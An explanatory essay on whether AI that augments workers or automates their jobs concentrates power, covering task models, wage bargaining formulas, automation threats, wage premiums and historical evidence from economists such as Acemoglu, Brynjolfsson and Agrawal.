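# Does augmenting workers or automating them concentrate more power?

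## What augmentation, automation and power mean

Automation moves a task from a worker to a machine. Augmentation leaves the task with the worker and makes the worker better or faster at it. For example, a robot that installs electrical cable automates part of an electrician's work, while a powered cable stripper augments the electrician.

Many economists and AI companies hold that artificial intelligence should mostly assist workers rather than replace them, partly for reasons of productivity and partly for reasons of power. An employer who still needs workers has to negotiate with them, and a government that relies on taxes from workers has some reason to keep them content. If this is right, the choice between assisting and replacing workers also affects power concentration, meaning a shift of control over economic or political outcomes to fewer people, with weaker checks from everyone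 else.

Some economists think the technology itself matters much less than competition, unions and laws, which determine who gains whether it augments workers or automates their jobs. Others suspect that assistance most helps people who already have skill or capital, so augmentation could also widen gaps. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people often mean different things by "augmentation" and, even more so, by "power".

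### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economists who study automation now use the task model. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Machines and different kinds of workers vary in how well they do each task, and a task tends to go to whichever has the comparative advantage in it. *Tasks At Work* (2025), a review of this research by Daron Acemoglu, Fredric Kong and Pascual Restrepo, sorts technical change by its effect on this allocation. A technology can make capital or a group of workers more productive in tasks they already do. It can also let capital take over tasks from labor, or create new tasks.

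Pay depends on the expertise a worker brings to the tasks. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that expertise earns money only if it is scarce and some valuable activity requires it. They compare two jobs that both consist of directing traffic. School crossing guards in the United States earn around $40,000 a year, and air traffic controllers earn about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days. Air traffic controllers need years of classes followed by thousands of hours of apprenticeship, so crossing guards cannot fill a shortage of controllers.

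It follows that a technology can hurt workers without taking their jobs. It only has to make what they know common.

### Five kinds of technology

To show how much depends on a tool's design, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Doing the full job requires vocational training and a federal certificate.

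The first tool, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on a hard hat to guide an uncertified person through an inspection or repair. Its makers would like to use robots eventually, but for now it needs a human who can handle a screwdriver and follow directions. The economists class it as pure automation because the machine now supplies the expertise. To the people using it, it looks like assistance, since it lets them do work that would otherwise be beyond them. But an airline would have no reason to keep paying mechanics' wages for that work, and pay would fall even if the airline hired more people.

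The AMT Assistant is software that works only with a trained aircraft mechanic. The mechanic uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes, and the software suggests which tests to run, fills in the regulatory paperwork and generates realistic practice cases. It lets mechanics take on rarer and harder faults. It also lets junior mechanics do some work that only senior mechanics could do before, which is good for the junior mechanics and the airline but less good for the senior mechanics.

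AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first in a simulator and then with live support in the field. Spaceflight firms need expertise that few people have, so the retrained mechanics don't displace other workers.

From cases like these the three economists arrive at five kinds of technology. Their examples in the table come mostly from electrical work.

| Kind | What it does | Example | Value of expertise | Labor's share of income |
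|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Makes workers more effective at tasks they already do | Powered cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes a machine better at what it already does | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| Automation | Moves tasks from workers to machines | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down |
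| Expertise-leveling | Lets less expert workers do what only experts could do | Pulse oximeter, which replaces a blood draw and a laboratory test | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down |
| New task creation | Gives rise to work that requires new expertise | Ethernet and fiber-optic networks in buildings | Up | Up |

Only new task creation counts as "unambiguously pro-worker" in this scheme. Acemoglu and colleagues argue for steering AI toward it, but the classification is useful even to someone who rejects their policies. Real products combine categories, as the Assistant does, and the same product can belong in different rows for different people.

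The automation row needs a qualification, because it matters which task the machine takes over. Word processors automated part of a screenwriter's work and screenwriters welcomed them, but they resisted AI, including with a long strike in 2023. Studios pay screenwriters to craft stories, so a machine that drafts stories threatens the work they sell, while one that retypes pages saves them labor they aren't paid for.

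"Unambiguously" is also a little too strong. Liftoff has no losers because its inventors assumed a field with almost no incumbents, and they concede that such tools may be rare. New jobs need not involve new expertise either. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because almost anyone could learn the work quickly. The scheme also ranks technologies by their effect on the value of expertise, which isn't the same as power. The spaceflight sector in the example consists of a handful of companies. A technician with rare skills and four possible employers is probably well paid, but isn't in a strong position in a dispute with one of them.

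### "Augmentation" and "labor-augmenting"

The first row of the table contains a trap. In everyday use, augmentation covers any tool that makes a worker more capable while the worker keeps doing the task. "Labor-augmenting" is a much narrower term from the theory of economic growth. Growth theorists write the output of an economy as

Y = F(A_K·K, A_L·L)

where K is capital, L is labor, and the two A terms say how productive each is. Labor-augmenting technology is a rise in A_L. It acts as if the economy had more workers.

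A rise in A_L has two opposing effects on wages. If A_L rises by 1 percent, each hour of work counts for 1 percent more, which pushes the hourly wage up by 1 percent. But effective labor also becomes more plentiful relative to machines, which pushes the wage down by s/σ percent, where s is capital's share of income and σ measures how easily firms can swap capital for labor. The wage falls only if σ is smaller than s. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018) considers the values needed for labor demand to fall unrealistic. In its task model, by contrast, automation always lowers labor's share of income and can lower the wage under realistic assumptions.

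That result applies to a whole economy, though, and wages can fall more easily within one occupation. If electricians wire buildings twice as fast and the price of wiring drops by more than half, each electrician earns less, and other people get cheaper buildings. So a tool can fit the formal term and still lower the pay of the workers who use it.

The confusion is common enough that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) changed the wording of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses US payroll records to follow employment in jobs exposed to AI, especially among young workers. Earlier versions divided AI use into "automative" and "augmentative", labels taken from the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic classifies what people ask its model Claude to do. The August 2026 version uses "complementary usage" instead of "augmentative", citing the formal meaning of labor-augmenting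 change.

The new wording is better, but it still describes how people use a chatbot, not what happens to their jobs. Someone wearing the Automator's hard hat would interact constantly with the machine, and an observer could easily classify that interaction as complementary.

At the other extreme, *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) sets six conditions for genuine augmentation. The gain must remain after counting all the time people spend checking and repairing the machine's output. People must keep real control, and responsibility for errors must be clear. Over the longer run, the work must continue to teach people things, offer them a career and give them a sense of purpose. This is a sensible standard for managers to aim at, but using it as a definition makes "augmentation is good for workers" true almost automatically, and the argument becomes one about how often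 anything qualifies. The looser everyday meaning is more useful for testing the claim, because it leaves open the possibility that the claim is false.

### Power at work, in the labor market and in politics

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts a definition from the sociologist Max Weber: an actor is powerful to the extent that it can bring about the results it wants, even when other people resist. This is a good general definition, but the results a worker might want differ a lot between the workplace, the job market and elections.

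In the workplace, power is a say over the pace, schedule and monitoring of work, and over whether and on what terms management brings in a new system. Pay is a poor measure of this power because, as Marinescu and Rosenfeld (2022) point out in *A Landscape Report*, a firm can pay well and still give its workers no say in their conditions. The technology alone doesn't determine who has power either. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that talks custodial workers through their tasks and checks the results by camera, with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technically very similar, but the designers of Empowerment Companion meant it to support workers' autonomy, while the Flex app apparently serves central control. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out employers finding Empowerment Companion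 more profitable when they use it like the Flex app.

Power in the labor market comes from being able to leave. Marinescu and Rosenfeld call this exit, as opposed to voice inside the firm. They say it depends on the number and quality of other jobs, on savings and benefits that let a person go without work for a while, and on how hard the worker would be to replace. Where few employers compete for a kind of worker, pay drops below what the worker's output is worth. In one estimate they cite, American manufacturing workers receive 65 cents of each additional dollar they bring in. In another, workers at large US firms receive 83 cents on average, but 94 cents at the least productive quarter of firms and 62 cents at the most productive quarter. This difference suggests that workers do not automatically share in whatever makes a firm more productive.

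Political power is influence over laws and governments. Work affects who has it because rulers have needed workers, soldiers and officials. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains that elected governments have an economic interest in their citizens as well as a duty to them, since healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Automation on a large enough scale would weaken that interest. Stead and Hobbs list "human redundancy" among the mechanisms that could lock an extreme concentration of power in place. Both works are mainly about futures in which a tiny group controls nearly everything, which is far more extreme than an ordinary fall in wages.

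Gains in power at one of these levels don't automatically carry over to another. A programmer with five job offers may have no vote in the country where she works. Nurses with a strong union may have plenty of say over their shifts but no other hospital in town to work for.

### Wages, shares and premiums

Writers on this question often use three measures as stand-ins for power. The wage is what a worker earns for a given amount of work. The labor share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the labor share in the United States fell from 58 percent of national income in 1981 to 52 percent in 2016, and in manufacturing it fell from 74 percent of value added to 46 percent. The skill premium is the pay of more skilled workers relative to that of less skilled ones.

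The labor share, individual workers' pay and the skill premium can easily move separately. Suppose a firm has ten workers who each produce goods worth 60 and earn 35. Wages come to 350 out of 600, a labor share of 58 percent. If the firm replaces five of them with machines that produce just as much, and the other five keep the same pay, the labor share halves to 29 percent. If experts earn 60 and novices 40, and a leveling tool lifts the novices to 50, the skill premium drops from 50 percent to 20 percent, whether or not the owners' share grows.

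Higher output can also leave pay unchanged. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours, higher profit and fewer jobs as possible results, depending on factors such as competition, ownership and collective bargaining.

### A formula for the bargain

Bargaining power, a worker's ability to obtain a share of the value produced, needs something more exact. Labor economists start from what each side would get if the two failed to agree. They call this the outside option; "fallback" is plainer. A worker's fallback might be another job or unemployment benefits. An employer's might be another applicant, an empty desk or a machine. What the two produce together over and above both fallbacks is the surplus, and they bargain over how to divide it. The wage is then

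w = b + β(y − b − v)

Here y is the value produced with the worker, b is the worker's fallback, v is the employer's fallback, and β is the worker's share of the surplus, between 0 and 1. The worker gets b plus a share β of what remains of y after subtracting both fallbacks. Unions and similar institutions affect what the worker gets largely by changing β.

If β is 0.5, the worker and the employer split the surplus evenly. At the start, the worker produces $60,000 a year and could get $20,000 elsewhere, while the employer could get $10,000 without the worker. Subtracting those two alternatives from $60,000 leaves a surplus of $30,000. The worker's wage is the $20,000 available elsewhere plus half the surplus, or $35,000.

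| Situation | y | b | v | Wage | Worker's share of output | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 60 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 58% | 25 |
| A tool raises output | 80 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 56% | 35 |
| The tool also makes the worker easier to replace | 80 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 44% | 45 |
| A machine is merely available | 60 | 20 | 35 | 22.5 | 37.5% | 37.5 |

In the second row, augmentation works as its supporters hope. Output rises by 20 and the wage by 10, so the pass-through (the fraction of the productivity gain that reaches the worker as pay) is one half. The worker's share of output still falls slightly, because part of the original wage depended on the fallback of 20, which did not rise with output.

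The third row has the same tool and the same output. The only difference is that the employer could now get 30 by finding someone else to use the tool. The wage doesn't change, and the employer keeps the entire gain. This isn't automation in the ordinary sense, since the worker is still there and more productive than before.

In the last row, the employer hasn't bought a machine, but the wage drops by more than a third because both sides know that one exists that would yield 35. If the machine yielded more than 40, the two fallbacks would add up to more than the worker produces, so no wage could satisfy both sides and the employer would automate. In this formula, the threat of automation and automation itself differ only in how much the machine would yield.

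In the table, as long as b and β stay fixed, the wage changes by β times the difference between the change in y and the change in v. Augmentation therefore raises pay if it adds more to what the worker produces (y) than to what the employer could manage without that worker (v). For a certified mechanic, the Automator adds much less to y than to v. The Assistant may raise pay for a junior but not for a senior. Liftoff works partly by raising b, the worker's fallback. If rocket companies start recruiting aircraft mechanics and b in the first row rises from 20 to 30, the wage rises from 35 to 40, even for a mechanic who never works on rockets.

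Economists have tried to measure the effect in the fourth row. Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, built a model of the US economy in which each firm with an unfilled job sees what a robot would cost and then either buys it or looks for a worker. The option of buying a robot strengthens the firm's position in wage bargaining. They fitted the model to quarterly data from 1985 to 2018 and found that the threat of automation holds wages back in booms, when workers would normally gain, while productivity rises and the labor share falls. The threat also encourages firms to create more vacancies, because an opening that a robot could fill is worth more, so hiring can rise even as the threat holds down pay. Lowering β in a version without robots did not reproduce the pattern; after one type of shock, wages rose in that version but fell in the one with robots. These findings are evidence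 from a model, which assumes that robots substitute perfectly for workers.

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, looked for the effect in American survey data, using an index of how easily machines could take over each occupation. More automatable occupations paid less, and experience raised pay less in them. He attributes this to the threat of automation, which would affect pay even where few firms adopt the technology. Occupations that are easy to automate could differ in other ways that also lower pay, so the result is only suggestive.

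Arnoud also found a larger effect where unions were stronger, which the formula partly explains. Suppose a union raises β from 0.5 to 0.7, so that the starting wage is 41 instead of 35. When the machine worth 35 appears, the unionized wage falls by 17.5 to 23.5, while the non-union wage falls by 12.5 to 22.5. The unionized workers lose more because they had a larger share of the surplus that the machine shrank, but they still earn more than the others.

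β can also move with no new machine in sight. Stansbury and Summers, in *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, attribute much of the shift of American income from workers to owners to weaker private-sector unions, a minimum wage that bought less, and pressure from shareholders. Some economists reserve the phrase "bargaining power" for β alone. That seems too narrow when a worker can lose a third of her pay to a machine that nobody has installed.

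*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) estimates that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of the marginal euro they produce, and that exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. Arnoud, by contrast, found the largest losses where unions were strong. The two findings could both be right, because Arnoud measured wages and Byambasuren measured the gap between pay and the value of output. With only one study from each country, it is hard to know which pattern is more usual.

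## The case that augmentation spreads power and automation concentrates it

The bargaining formula describes one worker and one employer. People who want AI to assist workers usually have a larger worry, about how employers and eventually governments will treat people they no longer need. The best-known statement of this worry is *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson 2022), named after Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson thinks AI researchers focus too much on this goal, because a machine that imitates people well is also a good replacement for them. He fears that if such machines take over enough of the work, the people who control them will hold most of the wealth and power, and everyone else will be trapped, with no way to improve their position.

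### How the trap works

A machine that copies an existing human ability substitutes for the people who have it, which weakens their bargaining position. If a machine instead lets people do something they never could before, it complements them. The new work can't be done without them, so they can insist on a share of the income from it.

Brynjolfsson accepts that a society rich enough to automate everything could share the proceeds, but he worries that the sharing might not last. People who live on transfers have nothing to withhold, so they would struggle to stop those in control from paying them less, or nothing. On this view, wages are safer than transfers because employers need the work they pay for.

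Much of the argument depends on where knowledge is. For most of history, useful know-how existed mainly in people's heads, and no single head could hold enough to run even a medium-sized business. Owners had to rely on what other people knew. They couldn't buy that knowledge outright either, since it went home with the worker in the evening. Once know-how is in digital form, a company can own it, copy it and sell it. Brynjolfsson connects this to the theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that no contract covers every eventuality. When something unforeseen comes up, whoever controls an asset that production can't do without has the upper hand. Workers control such an asset for as long as their knowledge stays in their heads. (Assistive tools can also record what workers know, so this part of the argument doesn't favor augmentation as clearly as the rest.)

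Brynjolfsson calls people "indispensable" when machines complement them. Employers then still need workers as a group, and the group can withhold its labor. Whether this helps an individual worker depends on how hard she is to replace with another person, or on whether workers can act together. A hospital can't run without cleaners, for example, but it can replace any one of them, so they rarely get to set terms.

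Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation is worth more than automation. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pots, but their medicine would have been no better. Most economic value since then has come from goods and services that even ancient kings couldn't buy. Better tools can also increase the number of jobs. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers much farther, and air travel grew so much that airlines needed more pilots. Median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, which Brynjolfsson takes as a sign that augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of that time, though he warns that newer technologies may not follow the pattern.

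### Why there might be too much automation

Brynjolfsson argues that researchers, managers and legislators all have reasons to favor automation that have little to do with its value to society. He uses this to explain why profit-seeking firms don't already augment workers more, even if augmentation creates more value.

Researchers who try to copy a human ability know the task is possible because people do it. Copying one is therefore a convenient project for a graduate student, whereas it is hard to think of a useful task that neither people nor machines have ever done. Managers can swap a machine into one task without redesigning the rest of the business, then compare costs before and after. Labor is the largest item in most company budgets, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers. Many investors also like businesses that can grow without hiring. Brynjolfsson thinks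 these habits lead managers to aim too low. Jeff Bezos changed how people buy books, whereas putting robot cashiers in bookstores might have saved him only a little money.

The tax system may also encourage automation. In 2021 the top federal rate in the United States was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains, although the two had been equal in 1986. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none, and points out that the one without employees generates much less tax. The comparison is a little unfair, since the other venture also creates a thousand incomes. A firm's choice should depend on how the tax on one more worker compares with the tax on one more machine. Acemoglu and colleagues agree with Brynjolfsson that US firms face a much heavier tax burden when they hire than when they invest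 in algorithms to automate work, and they would make the two equal. This remedy is blunt, because the tax on software affects the price of AI that assists workers as well as AI that replaces them.

Augmentation also needs trained people. Brynjolfsson cites research suggesting that companies may have to spend nine dollars on intangible human capital for every dollar they spend on machine learning. A firm that pays for training may lose the worker to a competitor, so firms train too little. A firm that automates, on the other hand, doesn't bear all the harm it causes. Layoffs can bring alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse to a town, and none of this appears in the company's accounts.

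Acemoglu and colleagues look for market failures among both the buyers and the sellers of AI. A company may buy AI for reasons other than productivity. Managers in conflict with a union may automate to depend less on its members, or even to get rid of the union. Managers without a union may still want to make well-paid specialists easier to replace, so that shareholders and managers keep more of the profit. They may do this even if total output falls, as long as their larger share leaves them with more.

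Companies that sell AI supply what these customers ask for. The largest AI companies already know how to build and market automation software, and start-ups that build on their platforms or hope to sell to them tend to follow their lead. Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that much of the field treats artificial general intelligence, a machine that surpasses people at everything, as its highest goal, which leaves little room for tools that need an expert user.

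Nobody has measured how much automation is too much. The three economists acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist of where AI investment is going, and they rely on anecdotes. They also consider explanations that are less convenient for their argument. Tools that support workers may be less profitable than the alternatives, or firms may expect general AI to make such tools obsolete within a few years. In February 2026 they doubted that such AI was close. The closer it is, the more a firm's reluctance to spend years building its workers' expertise looks like good judgment rather than a market failure.

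### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Much of the historical evidence for augmentation comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a study of how often new kinds of work appear and which inventions bring them about.

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words. To classify the answers, the Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 occupational titles, and its staff add new ones as they come across them. The economists compared editions of the index to date the arrival of new work between 1940 and 2018. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000, and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that had arrived after 1940.

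Autor and colleagues used language software to compare the text of all US utility patents issued from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as augmentation if it was close in meaning to what the occupation produces, as described by its job titles. They counted it as automation if it was close to the tasks workers in the occupation perform, as described in government job dictionaries from 1939 and 1977. A patent could be both or neither. A 1999 method for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for people who do nails. A 1976 mail-processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers, and a 1979 wash-and-wear coat counts as automation for laundry workers.

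Occupations with more augmenting patents gained more new job titles, and their employment and total wages grew. Automating patents brought no new titles, and employment and total wages shrank. The same occupations tend to attract both kinds of patent, which makes this contrast more convincing. Still, inventors might be drawn to occupations that are growing anyway. The economists therefore looked at patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which are much less likely to be a response to current hiring. Augmenting inventions still led to new work and more jobs, and automating ones still reduced employment.

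Automation seems to have reduced demand for labor more strongly since 1980 than before, while augmentation hasn't raised it any more strongly, although the economists warn that their measures are too rough to be sure. Between 1940 and 1980, a lot of new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services, so it did little for the factory and clerical workers without degrees whose jobs were disappearing.

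These findings are good evidence for a particular kind of augmentation. Autor and colleagues use the word for inventions that improve or extend what an occupation sells, such as stronger fingernails, while most AI assistants help with the tasks themselves. The work of a program that drafts code closely resembles the work of programmers, so this method would probably count the program as automation, even if every programmer kept her job. The findings are therefore better evidence for augmentation through new products and services than through AI assistants for existing work. Inventions also aren't the only influence on new work. Competition from Chinese imports slowed its arrival in the occupations it hit, and demographic changes that increased demand for an occupation's services sped it up.

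### What automation did to American pay

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have produced the main evidence that automation concentrates power. In 2022 they published a measure of how many of its tasks each group of American workers had lost to machines since 1980. They found that automation was the dominant cause of growing US wage differences. Patrick Kline, an economist at Berkeley, told MIT News that the finding was "intriguing" and that he expected it to restart the debate over technology and labor market institutions. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), Acemoglu and Restrepo refine the measure and look more closely at the kind of job that workers lost.

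They divide the workforce into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and immigrant status. For each of 49 industries, they estimate how far automation reduced labor's share of income, using robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery as indicators. They then assign each industry's loss to groups according to how much each group specialized in that industry's routine jobs in 1980. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

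When a group lost ten percentage points more of its tasks than other groups, its wages fell by about 24 percent relative to theirs. Task losses alone account for 66 percent of the differences in wage growth among the 500 groups, or 53 percent after adjusting for education, gender and the growth or decline of the industries they worked in. Displaced workers also compete for other people's jobs, which spreads the losses. Including these indirect effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation.

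Those estimates require strong assumptions, including that machines took over only routine tasks and that, within an industry, they displaced every group from routine work at the same rate. Technology is also hard to separate from institutions because, as MIT News reported, labor's bargaining power influences the pace of automation.

### Premiums as targets

The newer part of this work is about pay above what the same worker could get elsewhere, which economists call rents or wage premiums. In the bargaining formula, the premium is w − b. It may come from negotiation, licensing rules, or a firm's decision to pay well so that people work hard and stay. Extra pay for rare skills or unpleasant conditions doesn't count.

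A premium makes a job more attractive to automate. A firm compares the cost of the machine with the wage it actually pays, so if two workers are equally productive and one earns a premium, the firm saves more by replacing that one. Acemoglu and Restrepo add this effect to the usual account of automation. In the simplest version of their model, where groups of workers don't compete for one another's tasks, the percentage change in a group's average wage is

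g/λ − δ/λ − (r − 1)δ

Here g is the growth of total output, δ is the share of the group's tasks that machines take over, λ measures how easily the economy can substitute some tasks for others, and r is the group's pay markup in the automated tasks relative to its average markup. Growth raises everyone's pay, but automation lowers the group's pay because employers need it for fewer tasks. If r is above 1, the group's pay falls further because the tasks it lost paid above-average markups.

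In the model, the lowest-paid members of each group earn no premium, so they lose only from the general fall in demand for the group's work. People higher up also lose their premiums. At the very top, wages fall less again if machines can't yet do some of the best jobs. The data fit this pattern quite well. For every ten points of lost tasks, wages fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of a group's pay range, by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles, and by about the same at the 99th percentile as at the bottom. So automation widened the pay gaps between groups but narrowed them within the affected groups, mostly by removing their better jobs.

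Wages near the top of a group could fall because people lost high-paying jobs, or because they kept those jobs but accepted lower pay since a machine could replace them. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also tracked where people worked. They identified jobs with high wage premiums using pay differences between industries and occupations, how much people's wages fell after layoffs, and how rarely people quit. Groups more exposed to automation moved out of such jobs faster. On average, the automated jobs had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could get elsewhere, and the loss of this premium explains about a fifth of the fall in exposed groups' relative wages.

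Replacing these workers can also be wasteful. Take the worker from the earlier table who produces 60, earns 35 and could earn 20 elsewhere, and suppose a contract fixes the wage. The employer keeps 25, so it will buy a machine that would leave it with 35. The employer gains 10, but the worker loses 15 by moving to the other job, so their combined income falls from 60 to 55.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that savings from automation raised US productivity by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, and that losses of this kind cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain. In *Study*, an MIT news article about the research, Acemoglu suggests that this is one reason productivity has grown slowly despite many patents and new technologies.

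In the example, the worker loses the job because the wage can't fall. In Leduc and Liu's model of the automation threat, the wage is negotiable, so the same worker would stay and accept 22.5, and nobody would waste the 5. A union facing such a machine may have to choose between the wage and the job, and it can't keep both in either model.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, making workers more productive at tasks they already do doesn't force anyone out of a good job. This supports the case for augmentation, but it depends partly on the assumption that the wage premium for each task is fixed. That assumption rules out a tool that leaves people in their jobs but makes them easier to replace.

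### When automation feeds itself

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, describe a different trap, in which firms automate because other firms have automated. The name comes from the "big push", an old idea in development economics that building many factories at once can succeed where building one would fail. A modern factory with high fixed costs may be profitable only if other factories are also paying wages, because those wages create customers.

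With generative AI, the company that trains the model bears most of the fixed cost. A law office or design studio that automates can rent AI by use and stop paying when orders stop. If it keeps a human team that works with AI, it has to meet the payroll in bad months too. In the model, each firm compares the extra profit that a full team brings in with the payroll it would save by automating:

gain from keeping the team = κM − D

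M is the size of the local market, D is the payroll saved, and κ is the extra profit per unit of demand that a full team earns, perhaps because customers pay more for customized or checked work. M depends on local wages because workers spend part of their pay locally, so each firm that automates slightly shrinks the market for all the others.

Both outcomes can sustain themselves, as an example with Banerjee and Wang's central values shows. Suppose a full team costs 100, AI could replace 37.5 percent of it, κ is 0.15, each unit of local wages adds 0.61 to demand, demand from other sources is 200 per firm, and wages stay the same.

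| | All other firms keep their teams | All other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Demand per firm | 261 | 238 |
| Extra profit from a full team | 39.2 | 35.7 |
| Payroll saved by automating | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Better choice for one firm | Keep the team | Automate |

With these numbers, if more than about 52 percent of firms keep their teams, the rest do better by rebuilding theirs. Below that tipping point, the rest do better by automating. When firms look ahead, their expectations also matter. From the same starting point, a firm may automate because it expects others to automate and the market to shrink, or rebuild its team because it expects the market to grow.

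The result depends on several conditions. A human team has to earn more than an automated service from each additional customer. Banerjee and Wang call automation "defensive" in this case because it appeals to firms as a way to survive on fewer customers. If automation earns at least as much per customer, no tipping point arises in that line of business, although layoffs there can still reduce demand for everyone else. The loss of customers also has to outweigh the fall in wages caused by layoffs, which makes teams cheaper to rebuild. Finally, displaced workers must not quickly find similar pay nearby, and local workers must spend at least as large a share of their income in the area as the firms' owners do.

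Even then, both outcomes are possible only when the share of a team that AI can replace falls in a narrow range. With the central values and fixed wages, that range runs from 35.9 to 39.2 percent. Every firm keeps its team below that range and automates above it. If wages fall by 0.15 percent for each 1 percent drop in employment, the range shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to 1.2. Banerjee and Wang call these figures an illustration, and other values give a range between 0.8 and 7.9 points wide.

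Inside the range, keeping the teams is better for the local economy, and temporary support could be enough to achieve that. For example, governments could buy services that humans have checked, or tax unattended AI for a while. Above the range, firms would automate again as soon as the support ended. AI keeps improving, so an economy might not stay in the range for long.

This is a trap because no firm can escape it alone, and under some conditions the firms' owners are worse off too. But the problem in the model is a lack of customers. The model doesn't include bargaining, and the problem would arise even if workers had never had any leverage.

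### From pay to power

The lost premium is probably the closest this research comes to measuring power. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because their employer needs them in particular, or needs their union's agreement. When those jobs disappear, the workers plausibly lose influence as well as money. But Acemoglu and Restrepo measured pay, and a well-paid worker can still have no say in how the firm runs.

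Employment growth is weaker evidence that augmentation spreads power. Nail technicians are a good example of new work, but an occupation can grow for decades without its members gaining much influence over their employers.

Employers can also use AI to gain control over workers without automating or augmenting their work. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how Teleperformance, a call-center company, has used cameras and software to monitor staff in Colombia who work from home. The software logs people as idle if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and it sends managers a screenshot if someone eats at their desk. A firm that can watch people this closely has less need to motivate them with extra pay, so workers may lose that pay and much of their freedom even though they keep every task.

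The link from work to politics is the least supported part of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues reason that automation raises the share of income that goes to capital, that relatively few people own most of the capital, and that concentrated wealth is a danger to democracy. Brynjolfsson makes a similar argument and warns that free trade went this way. Economists had proposed to open markets and compensate the people who lost out, but the winners became more powerful and did not provide the compensation. This is a good reason to doubt promises of compensation for automation. But in Brynjolfsson's account, a populist backlash then led to tariffs. Many of the people who lost from trade had also lost economic leverage, yet they helped to change the policy, presumably because they could vote, though the tariffs may not have benefited them.

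## The case that markets and institutions decide, whatever the tool

Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu and their colleagues want researchers and governments to favor technology that augments workers over technology that automates their work. Many economists who also want workers to do well think this is a mistake. Some argue that nobody can tell from a tool's design who will gain from it, because that depends on who else could do the work and how much more of it customers would buy. Others think the balance of power between employers and workers matters most, and that employers with too much power will use almost any tool to get more out of their staff.

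### Opening up a closed job

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) answer Brynjolfsson by arguing that when a machine takes over a scarce skill, it can open the job to everyone who lacked only that skill.

London taxis are one of their examples. Since 1865, drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets, known as the Knowledge, and most studied for three or four years to do it. The job combines finding the way, which few people could do, with driving, which many can. Once phones could find the way, almost anyone with a car could offer the same service. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but far more people got work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. (This counts someone who drives one evening a week the same as a full-time driver, so it exaggerates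 the growth.)

Digital maps are much like the Aviation Maintenance Automator. Acemoglu and colleagues focus on what certified mechanics would lose from such a tool, while Agrawal and colleagues focus on what everyone else would gain.

Their model has two tasks, both essential to the product, and only some workers have the skill for the first. Suppose one worker in three has it. A skilled worker who does both tasks produces 100 a day, and anyone can earn 60 a day through self-employment. Then a machine takes over the skilled task, so every worker can spend the whole day on the other one. This would double output to 200 per worker, but splitting a job between a person and a machine is inefficient, so each worker's day yields only 140. The machine costs 56 per worker, leaving 84.

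| | Skilled worker's pay | Pay of each of the other two | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 100 | 60 | 220 |
| After, if employers compete for workers | 84 | 84 | 252 |
| After, if pay stays at what self-employment offers | 60 | 60 | 180 |

Agrawal and colleagues call the move from the first row to the second a Turing Transformation. The skilled worker loses 16, the others gain 24 each, and pay becomes more equal. If every worker already had the skill, as in an earlier model by Acemoglu, the machine would not open the work to anyone new, and adopting it would only lower pay from 100 to 84. So the same machine can be good or bad for workers as a group, depending on how many more of them it enables to do the skilled work.

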